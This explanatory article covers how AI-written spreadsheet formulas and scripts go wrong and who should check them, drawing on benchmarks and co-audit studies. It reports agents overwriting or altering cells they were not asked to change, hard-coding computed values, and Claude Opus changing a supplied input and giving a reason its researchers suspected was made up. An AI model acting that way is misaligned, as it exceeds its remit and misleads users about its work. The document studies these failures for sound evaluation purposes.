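# Who checks AI-written formulas and scripts before they take effect in spreadsheets and other office software

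## How generated formulas and scripts enter a workbook, and how they go wrong

Spreadsheet programs such as Microsoft Excel and Google Sheets store data in a grid and use formulas to compute results from it. Many people who write those formulas have no training in programming. Large language models, which are AI systems that produce text and code from a written request, now write formulas for them, as well as scripts that automate longer jobs. Newer products based on these models edit whole workbooks. Microsoft builds one of these products, Copilot, into Excel, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer ChatGPT and Claude as add-ins that open in a sidebar.

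Vendors acknowledge that the output is sometimes wrong. Microsoft tells users to "review, edit, and verify" whatever Copilot creates before they rely on it, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* and Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* contain similar advice. People who build and study these tools disagree about whether the user should be the one to check the output, and about when the checking should happen.

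### Cells, dependencies and recalculation

A workbook is a file of one or more sheets, each a grid of cells. A cell holds either a typed-in value, such as a number, date or word, or a formula, which starts with an equals sign and computes a value from other cells. Columns have letters and rows have numbers, so C2 is the cell in column C, row 2, and C2:C9 is a range, or block of adjacent cells.

Formulas link cells into chains, so a change to one cell can affect others further along. If D10 contains `=B5`, Microsoft's *Display the relationships between formulas and cells* calls B5 a precedent of D10 and D10 a dependent of B5. According to Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation*, Excel works out which cells depend on which, then uses this to build an ordered list of formulas to calculate. If B1 depends on A1 and C1 depends on B1, changing A1 makes Excel mark B1 and C1 as "dirty" and recompute B1,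 then C1. Excel recomputes them immediately in automatic mode, which is the default, but waits for the user to request it in manual mode.

Microsoft says Copilot can edit a workbook only in automatic mode, so a formula it writes affects everything that depends on it as soon as the formula is entered. A generated change takes effect when it alters the live file, or something outside the file, so that other cells, people or systems can depend on it. Most of the debate about checking is over what should happen before that point and what can safely wait until after it.

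### Formulas and scripts

A formula computes a value and usually shows it only in its own cell, though it sometimes spills several values into empty neighbouring cells. A script is a list of instructions that can change whatever the program running it has permission to change. Excel has two scripting systems, the older VBA (Visual Basic for Applications, the language of Excel macros) and the newer Office Scripts. Google Sheets has Apps Script.

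The difference also applies to functions that users write themselves. A VBA function called from a cell formula cannot change another cell's value, format cells, or add or delete sheets, as Microsoft's *Description of limitations of custom functions in Excel* states for Excel 2010. Similarly, a custom function in Google Sheets can fill only the cell that calls it and the cells next to it, and it throws an error if that would overwrite existing contents. Google directs people who want to edit arbitrary cells to run the function from a menu instead, where it can ask for authorisation and then use every Apps Script service.

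VBA macros have full access to the user's desktop, while Office Scripts can access only the workbook and a limited set of web services, according to Microsoft's *Differences between Office Scripts and VBA macros*. This narrower access makes Office Scripts safer in one respect, but they can also run on a schedule through Power Automate, Microsoft's automation service, while nobody has Excel open. Excel's Undo command does not reverse an Office Script's changes, so Microsoft tells users to restore an earlier version of the file from cloud storage.

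Scripts can also produce a wrong workbook even when each line is valid code. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), a study of how to train models for spreadsheet work, describes a model asked to delete every column whose header contained a certain word. The model wrote code that went through the columns from left to right and deleted each match as it found it. Deleting a column shifts every later column one place to the left. If columns 4 and 5 both match, the script deletes column 4, the old column 5 moves into position 4, and the script goes on to position 5, so it misses the old column 5.

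### The North sales example

A small sheet is enough to show most of what can happen.

| Row | A: Region | B: Status | C: Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | North | Paid | 100 |
| 3 | South | Paid | 250 |
| 4 | North | Refunded | 80 |
| 5 | North | Paid | 120 |
| 6 | South | Paid | 60 |
| 7 | North | Paid | 200 |
| 8 | North | Paid | 150 |
| 9 | South | Refunded | 90 |

The user asks for "total sales in the North" and means paid orders only. The right answer is 100 + 120 + 200 + 150 = 570, and this formula produces it:

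`=SUMIFS(C2:C9,A2:A9,"North",B2:B9,"Paid")`

SUMIFS adds up the numbers in its first range, but only for rows that meet every condition listed after it. The user wants the answer in F2. F3 holds a sales target of 500 that somebody typed in, and F4 computes next year's target, 550, with `=F3*1.1`.

### Two routes from request to live file

On the suggestion route, the model proposes a formula and the user decides whether to insert it. *Write formulas with natural language using Copilot in Excel* (Privman, 2025) describes the steps in Excel for the web. The user selects F2, types an equals sign, chooses the option to ask Copilot for a formula, and describes what they want. Copilot returns a formula, a description of it and a preview of the result on the grid. The formula takes effect only if the user selects "Keep it" rather than "Discard". At its launch in December 2025, the feature handled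 one formula, or one column or range of formulas, at a time.

Copilot can also suggest a formula without any description from the user. As soon as someone types an equals sign, it can propose a complete formula based on headers, nearby cells and tables, according to Microsoft's *Turn Copilot formula suggestions on or off in Excel*. This leaves no written request to compare the formula with.

The other route is a spreadsheet agent, a language model that uses tools to read and edit a workbook over several steps. Copilot in Excel now works this way by default, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, though users can switch to a mode that presents a plan first or to one that only chats.

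tmobrien (2025), in *Building Agent Mode in Excel*, a post on Microsoft's Excel blog, gives the inside view. The software first sends the model a compact summary of the workbook along with the user's prompt. The summary covers the layout, the values, objects such as charts, and which formulas depend on which. The model can request more detail where it needs it. It then makes a plan, writes and runs code that carries out the plan in the workbook, examines the result, and goes round again if the result falls short of the request. For the North total, that would mean finding the three columns, picking a cell for the answer, writing the formula and reading back the number. The user can watch the changes appear and press a Stop button.

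On the suggestion route, the user chooses the cell and accepts the formula, while on the agent route the model chooses both unless the product pauses for the user's approval. OpenAI describes such pauses for ChatGPT in Excel, and Anthropic describes them for operations that Claude's add-in classifies as risky.

The amount of material to check also differs. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests spreadsheet agents on 321 business tasks, which require changes to an average of 593.5 cells in workbooks that average nearly 12 sheets. Checking that many changes is very different from reading one formula before pressing "Keep it". The tasks were chosen to be demanding, though, so an ordinary request will usually involve far less to check.

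### Five ways to get it wrong

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft Research paper on helping people double-check AI output, defines a mistake as any part of the response that does not match the user's intent. The definition needs to be broad because a formula can be free of errors and still not do what the user intended.

| What the model writes | Where | What the cell shows | Kind of fault |
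|---|---|---|---|
| `=SUMIFS(C2:C7,A2:A9,"North",B2:B9,"Paid")` | F2 | #VALUE! | Visible error |
| `=SUMIFS(C2:C7,A2:A7,"North",B2:B7,"Paid")` | F2 | 420 | Silent error |
| `570` | F2 | 570 | Hard-coded value |
| `=SUMIFS(C2:C9,A2:A9,"North")` | F2 | 650 | Misread request |
| `=SUMIFS(C2:C9,A2:A9,"North",B2:B9,"Paid")` | F3 | 570 | Side effect |

A **visible error** is a fault that the program displays. SUMIFS requires all its ranges to have the same number of rows and columns. In the first formula, the amounts stop at row 7 while the regions and statuses run to row 9, so Excel shows #VALUE! instead of a number. Microsoft's *How to correct a #VALUE! error in the SUMIF/SUMIFS function* explains almost the same mistake, using sales of apples in Bellevue.

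This warning depends on which function the model happened to choose. SUMIF, a similar function that takes a single condition, accepts ranges of different sizes, so mismatched ranges do not trigger the same warning. Even a visible error can still be hard to repair. Among the ten kinds of error planted in the debugging tasks of *SpreadsheetBench 2*, formulas that displayed error values were the hardest for models to fix.

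A **silent error** is a formula or script that runs and returns a plausible but wrong result. If all three ranges are shortened to row 7, they still match, so Excel runs the formula without an error message. F2 then shows 420, which leaves out the 150 in row 8 but looks plausible to anyone who has not added up the column. Microsoft's developers ran into this problem while building their agent, and tmobrien reports that "many spreadsheet errors are silent" and stay hidden until they spread into bad analysis.

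The debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* include many faults that can hide this way, such as amounts counted twice, averages over the wrong range, reversed signs and mismatched units. One of its case studies shows how such a fault can arise in a bigger file. An agent had to fill in missing parts of a bank's financial model. It wrote the textbook formula for book value per share, total equity divided by shares outstanding, but its cell references pointed to the wrong rows.

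**Hard-coded value.** The model works out the total elsewhere, perhaps in its own code, and types 570 into F2 instead of a formula. The number is correct today, but if the customer in row 5 gets a refund tomorrow, the right total falls to 450 and F2 still shows 570. Comparing the displayed number with the right answer today won't reveal the problem, because the two match. A person or a program has to inspect the cell's contents to find it.

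A live formula can also contain a hardcoded constant. If someone adds `+150` to the end of the formula that returns 420 to include the order in row 8, the cell shows 570. The rest of the formula still updates, but the 150 stays the same even if that order changes. *SpreadsheetBench 2* treats hardcoded constants in formulas as a separate error type.

**Misread request.** The fourth formula adds every order in the North, including the refunded 80, and returns 650. In some companies that would be the right answer to "total sales in the North". It is wrong here only because the user meant paid orders and didn't say so in the prompt. Gordon and colleagues call this problem intent matching, in which users have to express what they want in a way the model will interpret correctly, and then check whether it did. They add that a user who sees the result may realise that the original intention was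 mistaken. Somebody looking at 650 might notice the refunds and only then decide whether they belong in the total.

No inspection of the formula alone can settle this one. A checker has to know, or ask, what the user meant.

A **side effect** is a change to something the user did not ask to have changed. In the last row of the table, the formula and its result are correct, but the agent has put the formula in F3, overwriting the target of 500. As a result, F4, which computes next year's target, now shows 627 instead of 550. A person who checks only the new total will find nothing wrong.

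Unintended changes to existing cells are mostly a hazard when an agent chooses which cells to edit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* listing in Microsoft's add-in store warns of unintended edits or deleted content when a request is unclear. The *SpreadsheetBench 2* prompt tells agents not to alter cells that already contain values unless the task calls for it. The benchmark gives each task one score for only the cells that were supposed to change, and a stricter score that requires every cell in the workbook to match the correct version. Under the stricter score, one wrongly overwritten cell fails the whole task. *SpreadsheetBench 2* also used an AI tool to classify the failures of one leading model, Claude Opus 4.6. The two most common causes were choosing the wrong cells and failing to inspect the workbook well enough before editing.

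### Where a check can sit

A check can come at four points between the request and the use of the answer, and each allows different things.

*Before writing*, the change is only a proposal, so rejecting it leaves nothing to undo. This is the natural time to ask whether "sales" includes refunds. However, a checker has to predict the effects on the rest of the workbook or rely on a preview.

*After writing*, the program has recalculated, so a checker can read real values, look for #VALUE!, and compare every other cell with its earlier contents. That comparison would expose the missing target in F3, but by then the edit has taken effect and F4 has already changed.

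*Before saving or sharing*, a bad change is confined to one person's copy. With autosave on, the user can pass this point without noticing, because Excel saves as the work proceeds. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* suggests turning autosave off for anyone who wants to experiment. Once Copilot's changes are saved, everyone with access to the file can see them, including people working in it at the same time. OpenAI suggests duplicating important files before starting.

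The last chance to catch an error comes *before anyone relies on the result*, and it may fall to a person who never saw the request. A manager who reads 420 in a report has no formula to inspect and no reason to suspect that row 8 is missing. When an Office Script runs on a nightly schedule, this may be the only point at which a person is involved, unless whoever set it up built in an earlier check.

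There are four main views about who should do the checking. The first is that the user should review and approve each change before it takes effect, with help from what Gordon and colleagues call co-audit tools, which are interfaces for checking AI-generated output. The second is that the program should apply the same fixed checks, such as the rule about equal ranges, to every change. The third is that a model should test the work by reading back the results and revising them until they fit the request. The fourth is that changes should take effect at once, with the differences highlighted, and the user should undo any that turn out to be wrong.

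## How often the output is wrong before anyone checks it

The error rate depends heavily on the size of the job. The best agents now get more than nine in ten short requests of the kind people post to Excel forums right, at least after experts have removed the ambiguous ones. On large financial workbooks, agents still get most jobs at least partly wrong.

### Short requests from Excel forums

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) contains 912 questions that people posted to Excel forums and 2,729 workbooks for testing the answers. A program compares the cells an agent produces with the cells an expert expects and gives credit only if they match.

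In September 2025, tmobrien reported that Microsoft's agent solved 57.2% of these tasks, compared with a reported 71.3% for people. A leaderboard from Shortcut, a rival spreadsheet company, listed its own agent at 59.25% and OpenAI's best entry at 45.5%.

Agents have since roughly caught up with that human score. Google reported 70.48% for Gemini in Sheets and described this as close to human expert ability. *WPS AI Excel Agent tops the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, surpassing Microsoft and OpenAI* (GMT8 Press, June 2026) reported 73.46% for an agent from the office suite WPS, which would put it above the human score. However, that article reads like a company announcement, and the overview page on the benchmark's site lists 70.48% as the top score.

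The scores above 90% come from a smaller set of tasks. In late 2025 the researchers released 400 tasks that experts had reviewed one by one, leaving out those that were too ambiguous or too simple, according to Sigurðarson (2026) in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, a post for the spreadsheet software company GRID. GRID's agent solved 91.25% of the 400. Another vendor, GPT for Work, reports its own result in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* and puts the leader at 94.25%.

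GPT for Work's staff reviewed their agent's 30 misses line by line. They counted 11 as real errors, such as a missing dollar sign in a formula (the sign stops a cell reference from shifting when someone copies the formula) and a script that made a destructive edit. They called the other 19 debatable. In one of these, the user wanted to delete the blank rows above a cell containing "Code", but didn't say whether a row counts as blank when only column A is empty. The agent treated a row as blank only if the whole row was empty, which didn't match the answer key.

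GPT for Work was grading its own mistakes, so it had a reason to be generous, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted only four of the 21 corrections it proposed. Even if all 19 answers are defensible, somebody still has to notice when the agent's reading isn't the one the user meant. The failure rate for users on this set was therefore between 11 and 30 in 400. It is probably higher on everyday requests, because nobody removes the ambiguous ones first.

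The same agent can also fail on different tasks from one run to the next. Sigurðarson ran one agent five times on the same 100 tasks, with the model set to pick its most likely next word at every step, and 12 tasks still switched between pass and fail. A typical run of GRID's agent on all 400 tasks fails 35 to 45, but only 14 tasks failed in all seven recent runs with its best-scoring model. GPT for Work reran the tasks behind its 11 real errors, and seven came out right at least half the time.

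This makes a one- or two-point lead on the leaderboard close to meaningless. Users also cannot easily learn from experience which requests are safe, because a request that worked last week can fail today.

### Large business workbooks

*SpreadsheetBench 2* is much harder. Financial experts built complete workbooks from company filings and other public financial data, then turned each one into a task by deleting parts, planting errors or asking for a chart. For each task, two finance professionals who had not written it then tried to solve it, to confirm that it had a single right answer. Of the 321 tasks, 100 involve completing a financial model, 97 involve filling in a simpler template, 100 involve finding and fixing errors with no hint of where they are, and 24 involve charts.

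Eight models attempted the tasks in the same software, with up to 50 turns each. Their instructions recommended inspecting the workbook, planning, writing and running a script, and then verifying the output before submitting it. The scores therefore already account for any errors the models caught on their own, and the remaining error rate is the one a later check would face.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best in *SpreadsheetBench 2*. The table shows its results on the three kinds of task that a program could grade cell by cell.

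| Kind of task | Target cells right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Financial model | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Debugging | 50.4% | 12.0% |

Across all three kinds, Claude got 77.2% of the target cells (those that had to change) right. It scored 34.9% on whole tasks, including charts, which a vision model graded against a checklist. Claude scored 62.5% on the charts alone. Without them, it completed 97 of 297 tasks, or 33%.

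### Why cell accuracy and task accuracy diverge

Part of the gap arises because the average task requires changes to about 593 cells, and one wrong cell is enough to fail it. If each cell independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, all 593 would be right only about 55% of the time. At 99% per cell, an agent would get about one task in 400 right.

Real errors cluster, though, because an agent often writes one formula and copies it across a row, and because other cells depend on the result. Some workbooks therefore contain a whole block of wrong numbers while others have no errors. If errors were independent, an agent that got 77% of its cells right would almost never complete a task of this size, but Claude completed a third of them.

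The published scores imply that even in the financial models Claude failed, it got about 84% of the target cells right on average. In a model of Procter & Gamble, for example, it got 88% right but miscalculated the ratio of debt to equity. The ratio should have counted only long-term borrowing, but Claude copied part of a formula from a neighbouring row that counted short-term borrowing as well. One of the ratios came out at 0.46 instead of 0.23, and nothing in the cell would alert a reader to the mistake.

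Side effects widen the gap further, because they lower only the whole-task score. In the bank model from the previous section, Claude got 3 of 73 target cells right. It also broke working formulas by filling in empty cells that they had treated as zero.

A further experiment suggests that the share of cells a model gets right is a poor guide to how many whole tasks it gets right. *SpreadsheetBench 2* ran one model, GLM-5, in four different agent programs on 50 tasks. The share of correct target cells stayed within about four percentage points across the programs, while the share of fully correct tasks ranged from 8.7% to 15.5%.

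### Finding errors in someone else's workbook

The 12% debugging result is relevant to whether a model could act as a checker. The agents did much better on some kinds of planted error than on others. Claude corrected 86.6% of the target cells when the fault was a reversed sign, 40.3% when a formula counted something twice, 27.3% when an average covered the wrong range, and 18.4% when a formula displayed an error value such as #REF!.

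Claude did not always fix the faults it found. In a 13-sheet model of the car-service company Monro, it found all three places where the model counted an amount twice but repaired only two. It left the third alone because it had grouped that error with patterns that might have been intentional, although two lines of the balance sheet plainly drew on the same cells. One of the affected cells showed 1,259 instead of 1,094.

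Claude also sometimes changed things it had not been asked to change. In a spreadsheet model of the software company Atlassian, it was asked to correct the font colours, which marked whether each cell held an input, a calculation or a link to another sheet. It made 13 changes, most of them to formulas that did not need correcting, and left the wrong colours as they were. In one cell it changed the value from −0.3 to 0.3, though only the font colour was wrong. An agent asked to tidy up a working model could introduce new errors this way.

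*SpreadsheetBench 2* sorts Claude's failures into six categories:

- misunderstanding the task
- not inspecting the workbook enough before editing
- changing the wrong cells
- running out of turns
- producing the wrong format or an invalid file
- anything else

Each failed task is assigned only to the category of its main cause, so the categories understate how often problems occur together. The most common main causes were too little inspection and the wrong choice of cells. Both happen before or during the edit, so a checker who looks only at the finished formula may miss them. For example, the debt-to-equity formula looks correct unless the checker compares it with the definition.

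The researchers also divided the agents' steps into inspecting, editing and verifying, and compared Claude with MiniMax M2.5, the weakest of the eight models. On debugging tasks, both spent more than 60% of their steps inspecting. On the other tasks, Claude spent a larger share of its steps inspecting than MiniMax did. Claude also averaged fewer steps on every kind of task, and fewer of its steps failed with an error.

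An AI model can fix an error and still produce a wrong workbook. When MiniMax hit an error during a template task, such as a script that crashed, it fixed at least one error 72% of the time, but only 7% of those tasks ended with a correct workbook. The gap was smaller for Claude on financial models. When it hit an error, it fixed at least one 50% of the time and completed 45% of the tasks.

*SheetCraft* (2026) reports that in a test with 1,750 user requests, GPT-5.5 wrote spreadsheet code that ran on the first attempt 47.4% of the time. With up to ten attempts, the figure rose to 96.6%. Both figures include code that runs but gives the wrong answer, so retrying can eliminate nearly all the crashes and still leave many workbooks wrong.

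### Newer models on the same tasks

The models tested in *SpreadsheetBench 2* date from early 2026, and stronger ones have followed. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, published scores for several of these newer models in its *Kimi K3* model card, a page describing that model and its test results.

| Model | *SpreadsheetBench 2* score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 34.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.4% |
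| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.1% |

None of these beats the 34.9% that the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. That is surprising, but the scores aren't strictly comparable, because Moonshot ran the Claude models in Claude Code, a general programming agent, while the original study used its own spreadsheet set-up. This choice affected results in the experiment with GLM-5, although Claude Code came only slightly behind. GLM's score rose from 17.1% for GLM-5 to 28.1% for GLM-5.2.

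Moonshot's page cites other test results from July 2026, and developers have released more models since. The top score may already be higher.

For *SpreadsheetBench 2*, people ran four commercial spreadsheet add-ins on 30 of the benchmark's harder tasks. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4%, and none of the four beat the leading models in the researchers' own set-up. Thirty tasks is a small sample, though, and the companies update these products often.

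### Building a financial model from nothing

Unlike *SpreadsheetBench 2*, where most of the workbook already exists, *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build complete workbooks, using problems from financial modelling competitions and a Wall Street training course. It tested more than 18 agents and graded their workbooks on accuracy, formula quality and format. Even the strongest agents, which ran on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often fell short of basic professional standards.

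The separate grade for formulas matters because a workbook can have the right numbers and still be useless. In one task, which called for a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, the agent in Claude's web app computed the results elsewhere and pasted them in as numbers. A test that compared only the numbers would have passed the workbook because they were correct, but nobody could trace how Claude had reached them.

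Another of the agent's mistakes was even harder to see. For each period, it had to add up four quarters of figures, but it used the wrong four. The final answers were still right because the quarterly figures were so similar, but the same formula would have given wrong answers with different data.

Yen and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade the workbooks, and it caught both of these faults. Its verdicts were 92% accurate when checked against 408 expert judgements. It was weaker on some details. When the researchers planted faulty absolute references (the kind written with dollar signs) in two correct workbooks, it missed both.

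*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MBABench-2.0, a follow-up benchmark with 101 new tasks and 129 criteria. The longest task would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

A workbook could be among the 84% that failed even if all its numbers were correct. To pass, it had to answer every numerical question correctly and also meet nearly all the quality criteria, some as minor as whether numbers line up on the right. The agents did better on numbers alone, but they were still less than 60% accurate on tasks of medium difficulty or above.

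Most of the numerical errors came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement. One agent misread an instruction that staff are paid every two weeks and modelled each payment as a full month's salary. In a case of poor judgement, an agent compared a gross profit figure that included other income with a budget figure that excluded it. The formulas in such cases can be flawless, so a checker has to read the instructions as closely as the workbook.

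One task shows how easily an error can go unnoticed in a large financial model. It asks for a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days, then a valuation as of 20 July 2027. Excel's standard function for this, NPV, would give the value as of 31 December 2026. An agent that forgets to adjust for the 201 days in between still gets a reasonable-looking number. Only one agent answered all 130 questions in the task correctly, and its workbook still fell short of the quality criteria.

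### Small problems in Claude for Excel

The best results come from a much smaller test. Grossman and Hsu (2026), in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, gave Claude's Excel add-in five business problems of the kind MBA students work on, with descriptions ranging from 130 to 1,420 words. They compared Claude's results with solutions they already trusted, then changed some of the inputs and compared again, which would expose any number typed in place of a formula.

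Every spreadsheet model that Claude Sonnet or Opus built was correct, and Grossman and Hsu compare their quality to that of a strong MBA student's work. Haiku, a cheaper version of Claude, sometimes made "glaring errors". Anthropic removed Haiku from the add-in during the research.

The one exception to the clean record came in the longest problem, about a power company, where Opus changed one of the data values it was given without being asked to. The model's logic was still right, and the change affected only the sixth significant digit of the result, too little to matter for the business decision. When the researchers asked why, Opus replied that the change made the calculation more numerically stable. Grossman, an expert in this kind of calculation, did not believe this. The researchers suspect that Opus made up the value and then the excuse, but they could not prove it without a separate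 investigation.

A user without that expertise would probably have accepted the explanation. The changed value is therefore more worrying than its size suggests, because asking the model about its own work is one of the easiest checks a beginner can make.

Five problems are too few to establish an error rate, and an agent may well do better on problems that have circulated for years. At least one of the five, a construction bid, had been given to language models dozens of times. However, Claude also did well on an exercise that the researchers believe was new to every model.

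Progress on small problems has been quick. Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2025), in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, tested an older tool that ran on GPT-4o. One of their eight simple test prompts produced a column of correct numbers where formulas belonged, next to a column of formulas that calculated nothing useful. Running the same prompt again produced different spreadsheets.

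### Which faults each test can catch

These scores are hard to compare because the tests do not catch the same faults. The table shows which of the five kinds of fault from the previous section each test catches.

| Test | Visible error | Silent error | Hard-coded value | Misread request | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, from Ma and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Only in the cells it compares |
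| *SpreadsheetBench 2* | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Partly | Yes |
| MBABench, from Yen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| MBABench-2.0, from Poeltl and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| Business problems, from Grossman and Hsu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, in the input data |

All five tests catch visible errors, and they catch silent errors whenever the result differs from the right answer. The two tests that compare only the displayed results usually miss hard-coded values. SpreadsheetBench has several workbooks for many of its questions, which helps catch hard-coded values if the same script runs on all of them, but not if an agent edits each workbook separately.

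*SpreadsheetBench 2* is the strictest on side effects. In the two MBABench tests, the agent starts with little more than instructions and inputs, so there are few existing formulas to damage. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the risk of letting an agent edit a workbook that a team already depends on.

None of these tests measures misread requests well. Their answer keys can mark a misreading as wrong, but the people who wrote the tasks worked hard to leave only one sensible reading. The previous section's request for "total sales in the North", which didn't mention refunds, would have been too ambiguous to include. Misreadings are probably more common in everyday use than any of these tests can show.

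### How often people get it wrong

To judge these error rates fairly, we also need to know how well people do the same work. People reportedly score 71.3% on SpreadsheetBench, but that is on the full set of 912 forum questions, before experts removed the ambiguous ones. On an ambiguous question, a person or an agent can choose a sensible reading and still be marked wrong. In an office, the person could ask a colleague what they meant. The score therefore doesn't mean that people get 29% of their formulas wrong.

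Taktile (2026), a software company, compared people with AI models at financial spreading, which means transferring figures from a company's accounts into a standard layout. People were correct 89% of the time. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored above 90%, while smaller and older models did far worse. The task is narrow, leaves little room for interpretation, and involves copying numbers more than designing formulas.

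*SpreadsheetBench 2* offers some indirect evidence about how often experts make mistakes. Finance professionals wrote about 400 candidate tasks, with solutions, for a test that depends on accuracy. Reviewers still rejected about 80, and 96 of the remaining 321 (30%) needed repairs. Not all of these problems were spreadsheet errors, since some tasks had unclear instructions or were too easy.

People's mistakes can also be expensive. Poeltl and colleagues recall that in 2008 Barclays bought 179 more assets from Lehman Brothers than it intended, because an unclear spreadsheet led a junior associate to make a mistake.

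None of this evidence includes an error rate for ordinary office workers who write their own formulas, so it doesn't show whether AI makes the average workbook better or worse. Agents may already match or beat many of their users on short, clear requests. They have done poorly on big financial models, but no one has tested people on the same tasks under the same conditions.

Building a workbook by hand would still differ from asking an agent to build it, even if the error rates were equal. The person who builds it by hand knows what they meant and has looked at each formula at least once, while the person who asks an agent may not have looked at any.

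## The case for asking the user to approve changes first

The argument for asking the user to approve changes first rests on three claims: only the user knows what they meant, the user has to answer for the result, and a mistake is easiest to stop before anything depends on it. If all three are true, the user should check each change just before it takes effect.

The claim about meaning is the hardest to dispute. Gordon and colleagues describe work with an AI tool as a cycle of prompt, response and audit, in which the user checks each response against their own intention. A program that finds 650 in F2 can't make that check, because the number doesn't show whether the user wanted refunds included. A model can ask, but it still needs the user's answer.

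Gordon and colleagues add that people used to sort out misunderstandings with each other, such as when a coworker misread a request. AI tools encourage people to make requests just as loosely, but there is no coworker to help work out what they mean.

The vendors' instructions make it fairly clear that the user is responsible for the result. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* advises against using Copilot for decisions in sensitive areas, including finance. Yet in June 2026, Microsoft introduced Copilot features for finance professionals. This advice is consistent with those features only if Copilot does the spreadsheet work and a person makes the decision. Anthropic doesn't recommend Claude for Excel for final client deliverables without human review, or for audit-critical calculations without verification.

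Such warnings also protect the vendors, so they are poor evidence that users can do the checking. Gordon and colleagues give a better reason to put the user in charge: the harm an error does depends on what the number is for. A faulty formula may hardly matter in a quick exploratory analysis, but it could be catastrophic if a company bases a critical decision on it. The user usually knows which situation applies, which is hard for software to determine.

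The North sales example shows why it helps to check beforehand. If the user rejects the formula meant for F3, the sales target of 500 stays in place and next year's target does not change to 627. Once the formula takes effect, someone has to notice the damage, undo it and find out who has already used the wrong figure.

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI ask users only to check the work before they finalize, share or rely on it, and users can do that after the change has taken effect.

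Researchers at Microsoft have built several co-audit tools to help people check AI output. As a compromise on timing, two of the three tools below write their results into the workbook immediately, but usually in a new column that no other cell refers to yet. The user can see real values and can delete the column without breaking anything.

### Turning the code back into plain language

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a technique called grounded abstraction matching. The user makes a request in their own words and a model writes code to carry it out. The software then translates the code back into plain-language steps, which the user can edit and submit as a new request.

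In their example, a journalist has a table of astronauts that gives each person's total hours in space and a list of their missions, with commas between them. She types "calculate average mission length". Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, writes a short program in the language Python, which she never sees. The software runs the program outside the workbook and puts the results in a new green column. A sidebar shows two steps, which amount to this:

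1. Make a new column called "Mission Length".
2. Fill it with the hours in space divided by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions.

The program counts an astronaut's flights by counting how often "STS" appears in the list of missions. "STS" appears in the names of space shuttle missions, so the program misses flights on other spacecraft. Astronauts with no shuttle flights get an empty cell because the program tries to divide by zero. Joseph Acaba, who has one shuttle flight and one Soyuz flight, would get 3,307 hours per flight instead of 1,653.5, and nothing about that cell would look wrong. The journalist notices the empty cells, finds "STS" in step 2, changes the step to count the commas in the list and add one, and runs the request again.

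The software uses fixed rules to produce these steps, so they don't depend on the model's description of its work. It breaks the Python into simple operations, such as selecting rows or counting, and fills in a set phrase for each one. The rules cover only common operations, and the software couldn't explain the code for 13 of the 159 requests in the study.

Liu and colleagues also fed the unedited steps back to Codex as a request, and the new code gave the same output about 85% of the time. A user who corrects one step and runs the request again therefore has to check the whole result, because something else may have changed. A newer model would probably be more consistent.

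In the user study, 24 people each worked on three problems with tables of about 25 rows. Half of them saw the restated steps. The other half used a version that encouraged them to break the problem into steps themselves and specify the kind of output they expected. The researchers counted every problem as solved, though in rare cases a participant had slightly misread the question. The group that saw restated steps averaged about 33 minutes, compared with about 28 for the other group, and 4.5 requests on the hardest problem, compared with 2.4. Neither difference was statistically significant.

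The steps did seem to help people recognise an answer that was partly right. One problem was to find houses that met three criteria, and the model often applied only one or two of them. People who saw the steps tended to notice this and add what was missing. Across the three problems, they built on a partly right answer 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group. People in that group were more likely to discard a usable answer.

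That is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence that restated steps prevent mistakes. Both groups got the same perfect score, which included the few answers that came from a misreading.

### Splitting a column and grouping its rows

A restatement of the code can sound right even when the code fails on the user's data. *ColDeco*, by Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, addresses this by showing what the code does to actual rows. In their example of a column of initials, the description says that the code takes the first letter of the first, middle and last names, as the user asked. But William Smith has no middle name, so his whole cell comes out empty.

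ColDeco, an Excel add-in, offers two ways to find the error. One is to click to expand the initials column into *helper columns*, which hold the intermediate results. The first click produces one column with the first and middle initials joined and another with the last initial. A second click splits the joined pair. The user can then see that the last initial is correct in every row and that the error starts with the middle initial.

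ColDeco also groups rows that behave alike and shows one example from each group. It tags every value, including the intermediate ones. The tags record whether a value is missing, blank, true or positive, or which category it belongs to if the column contains no more than three different text values. Rows with identical tags go into the same group. In the initials table, nine rows form one group and the two rows with no middle name form the other, so the user has two examples to look at instead of eleven rows.

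Ferdowsi and colleagues gave 24 people seven minutes to judge each of four generated programs. Two were correct, and two had bugs that affected a small number of rows.

| Program | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (48 attempts) | 43 | 3 | 2 |
| Faulty (48 attempts) | 20 | 12 | 16 |

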